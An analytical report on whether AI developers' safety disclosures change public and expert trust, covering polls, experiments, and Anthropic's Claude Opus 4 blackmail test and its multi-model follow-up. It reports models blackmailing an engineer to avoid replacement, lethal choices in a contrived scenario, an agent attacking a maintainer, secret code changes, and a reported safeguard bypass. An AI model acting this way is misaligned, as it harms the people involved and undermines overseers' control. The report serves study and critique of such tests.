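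*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment on an interface that shows the evidence behind a chatbot's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used the interface (*d* = 0.44), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance. The interface may also have increased trust among people who valued being able to verify answers and reduced it among people who noticed errors, which an average would conceal.

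By contrast, in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings about chatbot risks, 27 of 45 participants described more caution, more scrutiny or less trust towards answers that came without a warning. Their overall trust in chatbots stayed largely intact, so people can apparently check individual answers more often without thinking worse of chatbots in general.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did instead of asking about trust. Participants could complete a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When the researchers disclosed each system's accuracy, people got better at avoiding the bad systems but did not delegate more often overall. In Lee and See's terms, disclosure improved the resolution of people's reliance but did not change its level. A survey question about trust in AI might have missed this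 improvement.

More disclosure did not remove the problem. Erlei and colleagues also told one group about the quality of each system's data, which was enough to identify the good systems. The group still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating. These disclosures were true, and their simple scores were much easier to understand than a system card of a hundred pages or more.

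A developer could therefore publish an alarming result, lose some of the public's stated trust and keep all its customers.

### Cards and labels shown to experts and lay readers

Searches of preprints and the web found no experiment that gave specialists and lay people a real developer's system card, safety policy or audit result and compared how each group's trust changed. Such an experiment would settle most of these questions.

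The study closest to this question is *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read a one-page card about one invented supermarket system, such as a checkout that recognises faces, and a full report about another. They then wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. This suggests that a shorter document can help lay readers without hurting experts' work, but the study measured email quality, usability and preference, not trust.

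They also summarise an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed non-experts short and long versions of a model card. People found the long version harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Petty and Cacioppo would expect this of readers who take length as a cue. The result also gives developers a reason to publish long cards, even though non-experts find them harder to understand.

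*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) does compare novices with experts, but on explanations of loan decisions. Participants used a good AI system and a worse one. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts calibrated their trust across the two systems, as the persuasion model predicts. However, the difference between the two trust averages (*d* of about 1.8) is ten times the largest effect of the sycophancy warnings, and such a large effect in a preliminary study needs replication before anyone relies on it.

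Research on labels suggests that people care who vouches for a claim. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a doctor or other provider, and added value over usual care each made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the device. Information about safety management protocols, probably the label item closest to a developer's safety policy, mattered less. The effects varied with patients' familiarity with AI and their health literacy.

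Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about labels modelled on those for household appliances. One called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Trust depended largely on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, but the interviewees disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves. Fischer and colleagues also review earlier experiments on trust labels for AI, some of which found an increase in trust and some of which found none. Other researchers, including Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 news readers, have studied whether people trust writers or news outlets less for admitting that they used AI. This is a different question from whether people trust the AI's developer.

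Specialists are scarce, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have run the direct experiment. Suppose a system card changes lay readers' trust by 0.2 standard deviations more than specialists' trust, a difference about as large as the short warning's effect on moral trust. For an 80% chance of detecting this, even with an unlimited supply of lay readers, the number of specialists needed in each of two groups (one that reads the card and one that does not) is

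*n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

That is 784 specialists in total. With the 65 developers whom Bogucka and colleagues recruited, a difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same design to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

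## Anthropic's Public Record and other surveys of trust in AI companies

Developers also measure trust themselves. The Public Record is a survey series by Anthropic (2026) about what Americans think of AI. For the first round, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 or over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. For independent experts the figure was 43%, for the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and for state and local government 19%.

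Anthropic kept people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question in the total, so the other 85% do not all distrust AI companies. The question was also about who should have authority. Someone might expect Anthropic to report its test results honestly and still think that no private company should decide how AI is used. "Independent experts" is a flattering description because each respondent can imagine whichever experts they like. A named evaluator with a known funder might score well below 43%.

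Anthropic paid for the survey and had an interest in the results. It published them alongside its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models. A low score for AI companies in general does Anthropic little harm, and might even help it, since it presents itself as more careful than its rivals. But other pollsters also found little trust in the industry, so there is no particular reason to doubt the figure.

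### Why use is not knowledge

About 6% of respondents, whom Anthropic calls "integrated users," used AI at least once a day both for work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, close to the national figure of 71%.

Using AI regularly doesn't make integrated users an informed audience for safety disclosures, so their higher trust in developers doesn't show that people trust developers more once they understand AI. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day learns how well it drafts emails, but not whether the developer tested properly for help with biological weapons. A security specialist who refuses to use chatbots could judge a developer's report on hacking far better than that user could.

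Integrated users also trusted governments and experts more. A general tendency to trust would explain this better than chatbot use would.

They probably differed from other people before they ever used AI. Nearly two thirds described themselves as people who try new technology before most others or adopt it early, compared with 30% of the public. They were also more likely to be young, male, urban, employed and college-educated. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 29% of early adopters trust AI companies and 9% of everyone else does, and that using AI changes nobody's mind. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the national result:

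Public: 0.30 × 29% + 0.70 × 9% = 15%

Integrated users: 0.65 × 29% + 0.35 × 9% = 22%

Integrated users would then be seven points more trusting even though use had no effect on trust. Anthropic similarly thinks their lower level of worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

Worry that AI would displace jobs was higher among more educated Americans but lower among those who used AI often. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those with a high school education or less, and people who used AI at work every day were 16 points less worried than people who didn't use it at all.

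*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from Morning Consult, a polling company that sells its daily brand tracking to businesses. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. If using chatbots made people trust AI companies, trust should have risen as use spread. The decline doesn't prove that use has no effect, though, because bad news could have outweighed it.

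### How many people have an opinion to change

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight says in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) that it paid for the poll itself.

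The situation was a dispute over a new Anthropic model, apparently Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government acted after Amazon reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic then suspended the model for all users. To judge who was right, a person would have to know how dangerous that weakness was, so it was quite reasonable to admit not knowing.

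Some of the 56% may have understood the dispute. Verasight didn't offer "neither" or "independent experts" as an answer, so people who distrusted both sides had no other answer to choose. Those who chose a side may have been expressing a view of the Trump administration. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%.

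The same poll gives more evidence that using AI is different from knowing about it. People under 30 were much more likely than people aged 65 or over to use AI tools, but only slightly more likely to feel informed about this dispute over AI safety. In the younger group, 16% never used AI tools and 53% said they didn't know enough about the dispute. In the older group, the figures were 34% and 58%.

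Pollsters get very different results depending on whether they let people say they have no opinion. Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 for CNBC, as reported in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. In May 2026, the consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient, which both sell advice on public opinion, surveyed 1,566 registered voters and published the results in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026).

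| Source | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laughlin, March and April 2026 | Whether Anthropic will do the right thing | 17% trust it, 9% distrust it, 73% have no opinion |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | Net trust of −14 |
| Veleonis, May 2026 | Which of eight technology companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% choose none or are unsure; Google leads with 10% |
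| Financial Express, 2026 | Whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, will act responsibly on AI | About 76% distrust him |

Anthropic has net trust of +8 in Morning Consult's tracking, while Veleonis reports that voters view it negatively by at least 20 points. Both results can be right, because Veleonis measured whether people liked the company and surveyed only registered voters. The finding that 76% distrust Amodei is less credible. The reported answers for another executive add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to choose between trust and distrust. Many had probably never heard of Amodei and were giving their opinion of rich technology executives.

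Whether the federal government ranks above the AI companies also depends on the question. It ranks above them in the Public Record, which asked who should make decisions about AI, but below them in Morning Consult's survey, where its net trust to use AI responsibly is −28, compared with −14 for the companies. People seem to want the government to have authority over AI without being confident that it would use AI well.

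A safety disclosure, then, may lead uninformed people to form an opinion for the first time. Net trust can stay the same when this happens. If a disclosure moved 10% of Americans from no opinion to trust and another 10% from no opinion to distrust, Anthropic's net trust score would still be +8.

### Comparing AI experts with the public

Surveys of experts are a better test of how knowledge affects trust than surveys of users. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit, asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Far more experts (56%) than members of the public (17%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But nearly as many experts (55%) as members of the public (59%) had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

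This counts against the view that the public distrusts AI companies because it doesn't understand AI. However, people who are excited about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how knowledge affects opinions. Experts who work for AI companies could also disagree with those who don't, which wouldn't be visible in Pew's average.

An older survey suggests that experts and the public disagree more about some institutions than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared how much machine-learning researchers and the US public trusted organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Both groups distrusted Facebook more than any other US technology company. But the US military was among the institutions the public trusted most, while researchers had little trust in the military of the country where they worked. Neither survey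 shows how experts responded to a disclosure, because both measured opinions only once.

### Wanting disclosure and trusting those who disclose

In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. The published results list no "don't know" answers, so these figures probably include people who had never considered the subject.

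*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit founded by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. When asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. These add up to more than 100%, so many people must have chosen more than one. In the Public Record, 47% put legal liability for harm among the three things that would best ensure AI serves humanity, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

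Support for disclosure doesn't show that disclosure would produce trust. Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, doesn't depend on monitoring. People who demand test results are asking to monitor AI developers, and people mostly want to monitor those they don't trust.

Many people want disclosure from companies they suspect. In the Verasight poll, 43% said that companies' proposals for regulating AI were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public. Since 89% wanted compulsory publication of test results, at least 32% of respondents (43 + 89 − 100) held both views. When Morning Consult showed people a list of statements about US AI companies in May 2026, only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks. Developers had been publishing system cards for years by then, so most people either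 had not heard of the cards or were not persuaded by them.

People also expect disclosure to raise trust. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), a survey of 4,006 people in eight countries, lists transparent communication by AI providers among the most important measures for increasing trust, along with new laws and education. But people aren't especially good at predicting what would change their minds, and the Dutch experiments on government websites found much less consistent effects. Amodei also seems doubtful about communication. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that AI companies will regain trust by delivering benefits such as curing cancer, not through a glitzy marketing campaign. Such benefits might improve judgements of a company's competence or benevolence, but they wouldn't show whether it reports its test results honestly.

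An experiment on how people want AI to be governed gives weaker support for public oversight than the polls do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities, reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata did the fieldwork in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

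The researchers varied these features at random, so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices. People chose proposals focused on safety about 12 percentage points more often than those focused on innovation. They chose government-led proposals only about 3 points more often than firm-led ones, or roughly 51.5% of the time versus 48.5%.

People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government. People in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. There was also no clear preference when the proposals concerned AI in the workplace. Opposition to self-regulation is therefore not universal, although people do want the rules to put safety first.

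Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. More knowledgeable people supported regulation more, but support was not significantly associated with trust in technology firms. A person can therefore trust AI companies and still want them regulated, much as the integrated users did, so support for regulation is a poor measure of trust.

### How repeated surveys could detect the effect of one disclosure

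The Public Record has one round of results, from late 2025, which Anthropic treats as a baseline for later rounds. To measure how a disclosure affected trust, researchers need to ask the same kind of sample the same question before and after it.

YouGov interviews people about brands every day. Marketing Dive (2026) describes how YouGov ranked Super Bowl advertisements by comparing each brand's scores in the week after the game with those in the week before. An AI developer could compare its own scores before and after it publishes a system card.

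But trust could have changed anyway, perhaps because of news about the whole industry. The usual remedy is a comparison company that published nothing at the time:

effect = (developer's trust after − before) − (comparison company's trust after − before)

If the developer's net trust rises from 8 to 11 points and the comparison company's rises from 9 to 11, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 point. This assumes that trust in both companies would have changed by the same amount without the disclosure. It also assumes that the disclosure didn't affect trust in the comparison company, which is doubtful for AI, because an alarming test result from one developer may make people trust all AI developers less.

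Sampling error is a serious problem too. Count each person who trusts Anthropic as +1, each person who distrusts it as −1 and everyone else as 0. With Morning Consult's figures of 17% and 9%, the variance of these scores is 0.17 + 0.09 − 0.08² ≈ 0.254. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000, and ignoring the extra error from weighting, the standard error of the change between two months is

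√(2 × 0.254 / 5,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1 point

A change therefore has to be about 2 points to be statistically significant. Anthropic's net trust rose by 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026, which could easily be chance. Gemini's 6-point rise is too large to attribute to chance, unless Morning Consult interviewed far fewer people about Gemini. Subtracting a comparison company's change adds that company's sampling error. If separate samples rated Anthropic and OpenAI, the gap between their changes would have to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant.

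Few disclosures could have such an effect on the whole public. If 5% of Americans hear about a system card and their net trust rises by 10 points, which would be a remarkable success, the national figure rises by half a point. For an 80% chance of detecting that, even without a comparison company, researchers would need

2 × 0.254 × (2.8 / 0.005)² ≈ 159,000

people before the disclosure and as many again afterwards, or about three times the sample of the Public Record each time.

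A better design would interview the same people before and after a disclosure and look separately at those who had heard of it. These people would probably follow the news more closely than others, so researchers would have to compare how much each group's trust changed, not just its final level. They should also test people's factual knowledge before the disclosure, because someone who has just read about a system card will do better on a test about it. Since a national survey contains hardly any specialists, researchers would need a separate sample of them to compare their change in trust with everyone else's. No published survey of AI companies seems to have made this comparison.

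### February and March 2026

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety policy and dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee that they were safe. It would have been hard to isolate the effect of this disclosure on trust, even with a very large survey, because several other events happened at around the same time.

- Anthropic had advertised around the Super Bowl on 8 February. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the advertisements "clearly dishonest."
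- On 27 February the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, as Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.
- OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a day later, on the same day that the United States launched strikes on Iran.

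Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* reports that US downloads of Claude rose by 69% between 28 February and 1 March. It suggests that the public was responding to the highly visible dispute with the Pentagon rather than to the details about safety. That is plausible and would fit an audience that relies on visible cues, but nobody measured how many of the new users had heard about the policy change.

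OpenAI would have been a bad comparison company here because it was involved in the same events. Digiday reports scores from the analytics company Pulsar for how positive online conversation about each company was. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The formula gives Anthropic an advantage of 2.7 + 6.2 = 8.9 points, but over two thirds of that comes from OpenAI's decline. Google might have been a better choice, although its Gemini brand was already gaining trust for other reasons.

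Some people may also have downloaded Claude out of curiosity or to annoy the president. *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation* (Jarboe, 2026) gives a similar warning about YouGov's "consideration" scores, which measure whether people would consider a brand.

Taking a company's side in a dispute also doesn't mean trusting its safety claims. In a poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Morning Consult (2026) found on 25 February that 47% of Americans thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach, while 29% thought it necessary for national security. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found in March that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic over the defence secretary. But when Verasight asked in June who should judge whether a model was safe, only 14% chose Anthropic. Many people apparently thought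 the company was right to refuse the Pentagon but didn't want it to judge the safety of its own models.

American opinion of AI kept moving in the autumn, when Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac also ran polls on it. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, this 10-point rise in net favourability is 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. Navigator asked about AI itself, not the companies that build it. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies.

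## Claude Opus 4: publishing an alarming test result

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages. The *System Card* (2025) covers subjects from child safety to biological weapons, but the part that made headlines was three paragraphs long. In it, Anthropic reported that the model had often attempted blackmail during a test.

The testers told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to company emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

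It did so in 84% of runs of the scenario, even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic didn't say how much higher, or how many runs it had done.

So 84% is a share of runs in an invented situation, not a share of conversations with customers. To estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, one would need to know how often such situations arise:

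frequency in use = share of uses that resemble the scenario × 84%

If one use in 10 million resembled the scenario (an invented figure), the model would attempt blackmail about once in 12 million uses.

Anthropic published the result with several caveats. It had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The model nearly always described its actions openly. Anthropic described extreme actions like blackmail as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It concluded that the concerning behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

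"Rare" and "84%" are compatible because blackmail was common only in a scenario that testers had to construct carefully. But the two statements are four pages apart, and anyone who quoted the percentage without the summary left out an important caveat.

### The follow-up in June 2025

A month later Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models from several developers. The scenario was similar, except that the person having the affair was now a company executive. The news sites Dataconomy (2025) and iAfrica reported these rates of blackmail:

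| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

The bottom three rates aren't comparable with the rest. According to iAfrica, Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because the models misinterpreted the prompts and made things up, then tested them on an adjusted version of the test. Claude Opus 4's rise from 84% to 96% also doesn't show that it had become more dangerous, because the scenario had changed.

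In a more extreme scenario, most models took actions that would lead to the executive's death. Dataconomy reported that Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would currently deploy a model that way.

### From the card to the headlines

Some journalists kept the caveats, though people who saw only headlines learned much less. Fortune (2025), for example, called the May test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the testers had denied the model ethical options.

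- BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* has a headline that omits the fictional company, the affair and the lack of alternatives. The article's opening restores the word "sometimes."
- Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* makes it sound as if the model had threatened Anthropic's own staff. The subheading calls the affair fabricated, and the opening explains that the company was fictional.
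- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) doesn't mention a test in its headline. Its opening reports that the model can conceal its intentions, whereas Anthropic had found little evidence of systematic deception and described the blackmail as overt.
- PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* quotes "84% of rollouts" in its headline without any of the conditions. The headline also quotes an outside finding that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other the evaluator had studied. That finding came from Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired, and concerned an early version of the model, not the one that Anthropic released.

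The most important omission is probably the model's lack of alternatives. The BBC's headline describes what the model does when told it will be removed, but according to the card, it preferred to plead. A reader who knows only that the company was fictional could still believe that the model tends to choose blackmail over milder options.

The press covered the follow-up similarly. Nolan (2025) included the qualifier "up to" in her headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Futurism reported an "astonishing rate" in an "alarming new report." Harvey (2025) titled an article for the technology site eWeek *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*. Those models include o4-mini, which resorted to blackmail in 1% of runs.

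Nobody seems to have tested what people believed after reading these headlines. They probably remembered the word "blackmail" longer than the experimental design, but that is a guess.

### Candour, contrivance and alarmism

Software developer Simon Willison, who read the card itself, called Anthropic's cards "always worth a look" in *System Card* (2025). He enjoyed the new one as science fiction but complained that its description of the training data was as vague as he had expected. Finding the document interesting isn't quite the same as trusting the company more.

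The most detailed criticism came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that humans didn't intend) with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

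Summerfield and colleagues think the blackmail study has a similar weakness. Its designers put strong pressure on the model, removed other ways to meet its goal and made blackmail easy. The study therefore shows that models can resort to blackmail, but reveals little about how likely they are to do so in less contrived situations.

They also argue that many scheming studies lack adequate controls. For example, researchers may give a model two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. A control would keep the conflict but remove the threat of shutdown. Researchers could tell the model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavered as often about desserts, its wavering over shutdown would be poor evidence that it was trying to survive.

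In Anthropic's May test, the blackmail rate was higher when the system replacing the model had different values, so the model was responding to more than the opportunity for blackmail. But the rate was still 84% when the values were the same, so the difference in values doesn't explain most of the behaviour. A version of the test with no threat of replacement would help show whether self-preservation contributed.

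Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't necessarily violent at home, so a model's behaviour in one story may not predict what it does elsewhere. Anthropic partly supported this view in May 2026. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, it attributed the original behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. The Next Web (2026) objected that the harm is the same even if the AI is only playing a part. This is a good answer about the harm, but it doesn't help estimate how often a model would play that part outside a test.

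Anthropic had conceded from the start that its scenario was artificial. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of such tests in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The five authors, two from Anthropic and one from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that concrete examples of failure let developers measure similar behaviour and build safeguards before they give AI agents more authority. They also cite an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One incident doesn't validate the blackmail rates, but it makes coercion by an AI agent harder to dismiss as a laboratory artefact.

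A reader can value Anthropic's candour and still doubt its tests. Summerfield and colleagues admire researchers who state the limits of preliminary work, and they take the risk of scheming seriously. They worry that other people will later cite the work as firmer evidence than it is, as several headline writers did with the system card.

Critics have also called the publication of such results self-serving alarmism. A model that can plan blackmail sounds powerful, which may attract customers and investors, and public fear could increase support for the mandatory testing that Anthropic advocates. If so, publishing an alarming result harms the company less than it seems to, and is weaker evidence of its honesty. Summerfield and colleagues suggest, more mildly, that researchers who are sincerely worried about AI may read too much into their results.

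The card is poor evidence for the charge of alarmism. Anthropic put the finding on page 28, stated its limits and concluded that the risk wasn't major, which a company trying to frighten people would be unlikely to do. The charge fits the follow-up study better, since it was entirely about harmful behaviour and made Anthropic's competitors look bad too. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to this accusation about the blackmail tests specifically.

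### Why a silent competitor can look safer

In May 2025 the public had a blackmail rate for Claude but none for its competitors. A reader who took the lack of published rates for Gemini and GPT-4.1 as a sign that they were safer would have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous. A month later, the follow-up found blackmail rates of 95% for Gemini and 80% for GPT-4.1.

Suppose that 70% of developers have a model that would fail some safety test, and that half of all developers run the test. Those whose model passes always publish the result, but those whose model fails publish it only one time in five. These figures are invented. A developer with a failing model then stays silent 90% of the time, either because it never ran the test (50%) or because it hid the result (40%). A developer with a passing model stays silent 50% of the time. For a silent developer,

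P(model fails, given silence) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.78 ≈ 81%

A reader who knows these rates is certain that the candid developer's model fails and 81% sure that the silent developer's does. The candid developer's honesty may well outweigh that 19-point gap. A reader who has never heard of such a failure might put the chance that the silent developer's model fails at 10%, which makes the gap 90 points. That reader wrongly concludes from a true disclosure that the silent developer is more trustworthy.

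Developers who expect most people to react this way have a reason not to look for problems, or not to publish what they find. Journalists can help by reporting what other companies have published. Fortune, for example, noted that Anthropic had released a full safety report at launch, while Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for late or missing ones.

Testing several companies' models on the same scenario, as the follow-up did, also helps, but readers still need to interpret the rates carefully. Lynch and colleagues warn that they found failures by searching for them and that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were working with. A low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. A developer that builds its tests around its own model could therefore make that model look worse than its competitors'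 models.

Another problem is that Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario only 20 times per model. If a model misbehaves in 5 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%, so they advise against using these rates to rank models.

### What happened to trust

No published poll or experiment seems to have measured how the blackmail finding affected trust in Anthropic. Morning Consult's tracking shows no large, lasting fall in Anthropic's net trust between April 2025 and April 2026, but the card's publication was only one of many events that year.

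The closest experiment used Anthropic's account of the follow-up, a June 2025 post on blackmail. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects how the public sees it. They also gave one group excerpts from three texts about the dangers of AI: Anthropic's post, a paper on catastrophic risks, and a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. The analysis covers 97 people in this group, all in the United States and without a background in computer science or AI.

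Among readers of the alarming texts, confidence in what safety testing can achieve fell from 2.17 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. The other four groups read neutral texts about AI, and their confidence rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. The questions after the reading differed from those before it, which might explain some of that rise. Compared with the average change in those groups, the alarming texts lowered confidence by about half a point.

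The participants also had to pass a reading test, which included a question about what kind of experiments Anthropic had run (the right answer was artificial simulations designed to stress-test AI). So confidence fell even though the text included this caveat, which many headlines had dropped. Better headlines might not prevent a disclosure like this one from worrying people.

However, Hou and colleagues can't separate the effect of Anthropic's post from that of the other two texts. They also asked about safety testing, not trust in developers, and someone could lose confidence in testing but still respect a company for publishing its failures. The alarming texts had little or no effect on how responsible participants held developers for harm from AI, in scenarios ranging from a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours to false guidelines in a public health emergency. The study included no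 specialists, so it can't show whether informed readers react differently.

### Newer models

By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. That safety training was almost entirely chat conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own.

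In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with much less data by training the model to give thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas.

A score of zero on a known test is limited evidence of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The blackmail scenario has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned to recognise it from their training data. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

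Journalists also dropped caveats when they reported the reassuring result. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had eliminated the behaviour from its production models, and heise reported that the problem was now considered solved. Meanwhile, Lynch and colleagues found that newer models from several developers engaged in other kinds of misconduct in simulations, including secretly changing code and helping to conceal fraud.

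## The espionage report and Claude Mythos Preview: claims few outsiders can check

Most readers could not check two of Anthropic's disclosures about hacking. The espionage report described an attack that Anthropic found in its own usage records, and Claude Mythos Preview is a model that the company gives only to selected organisations. Readers had to take Anthropic's word or wait for somebody with access to check. By contrast, other researchers can build their own version of the blackmail test and run it on any model they can use.

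### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was responsible. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

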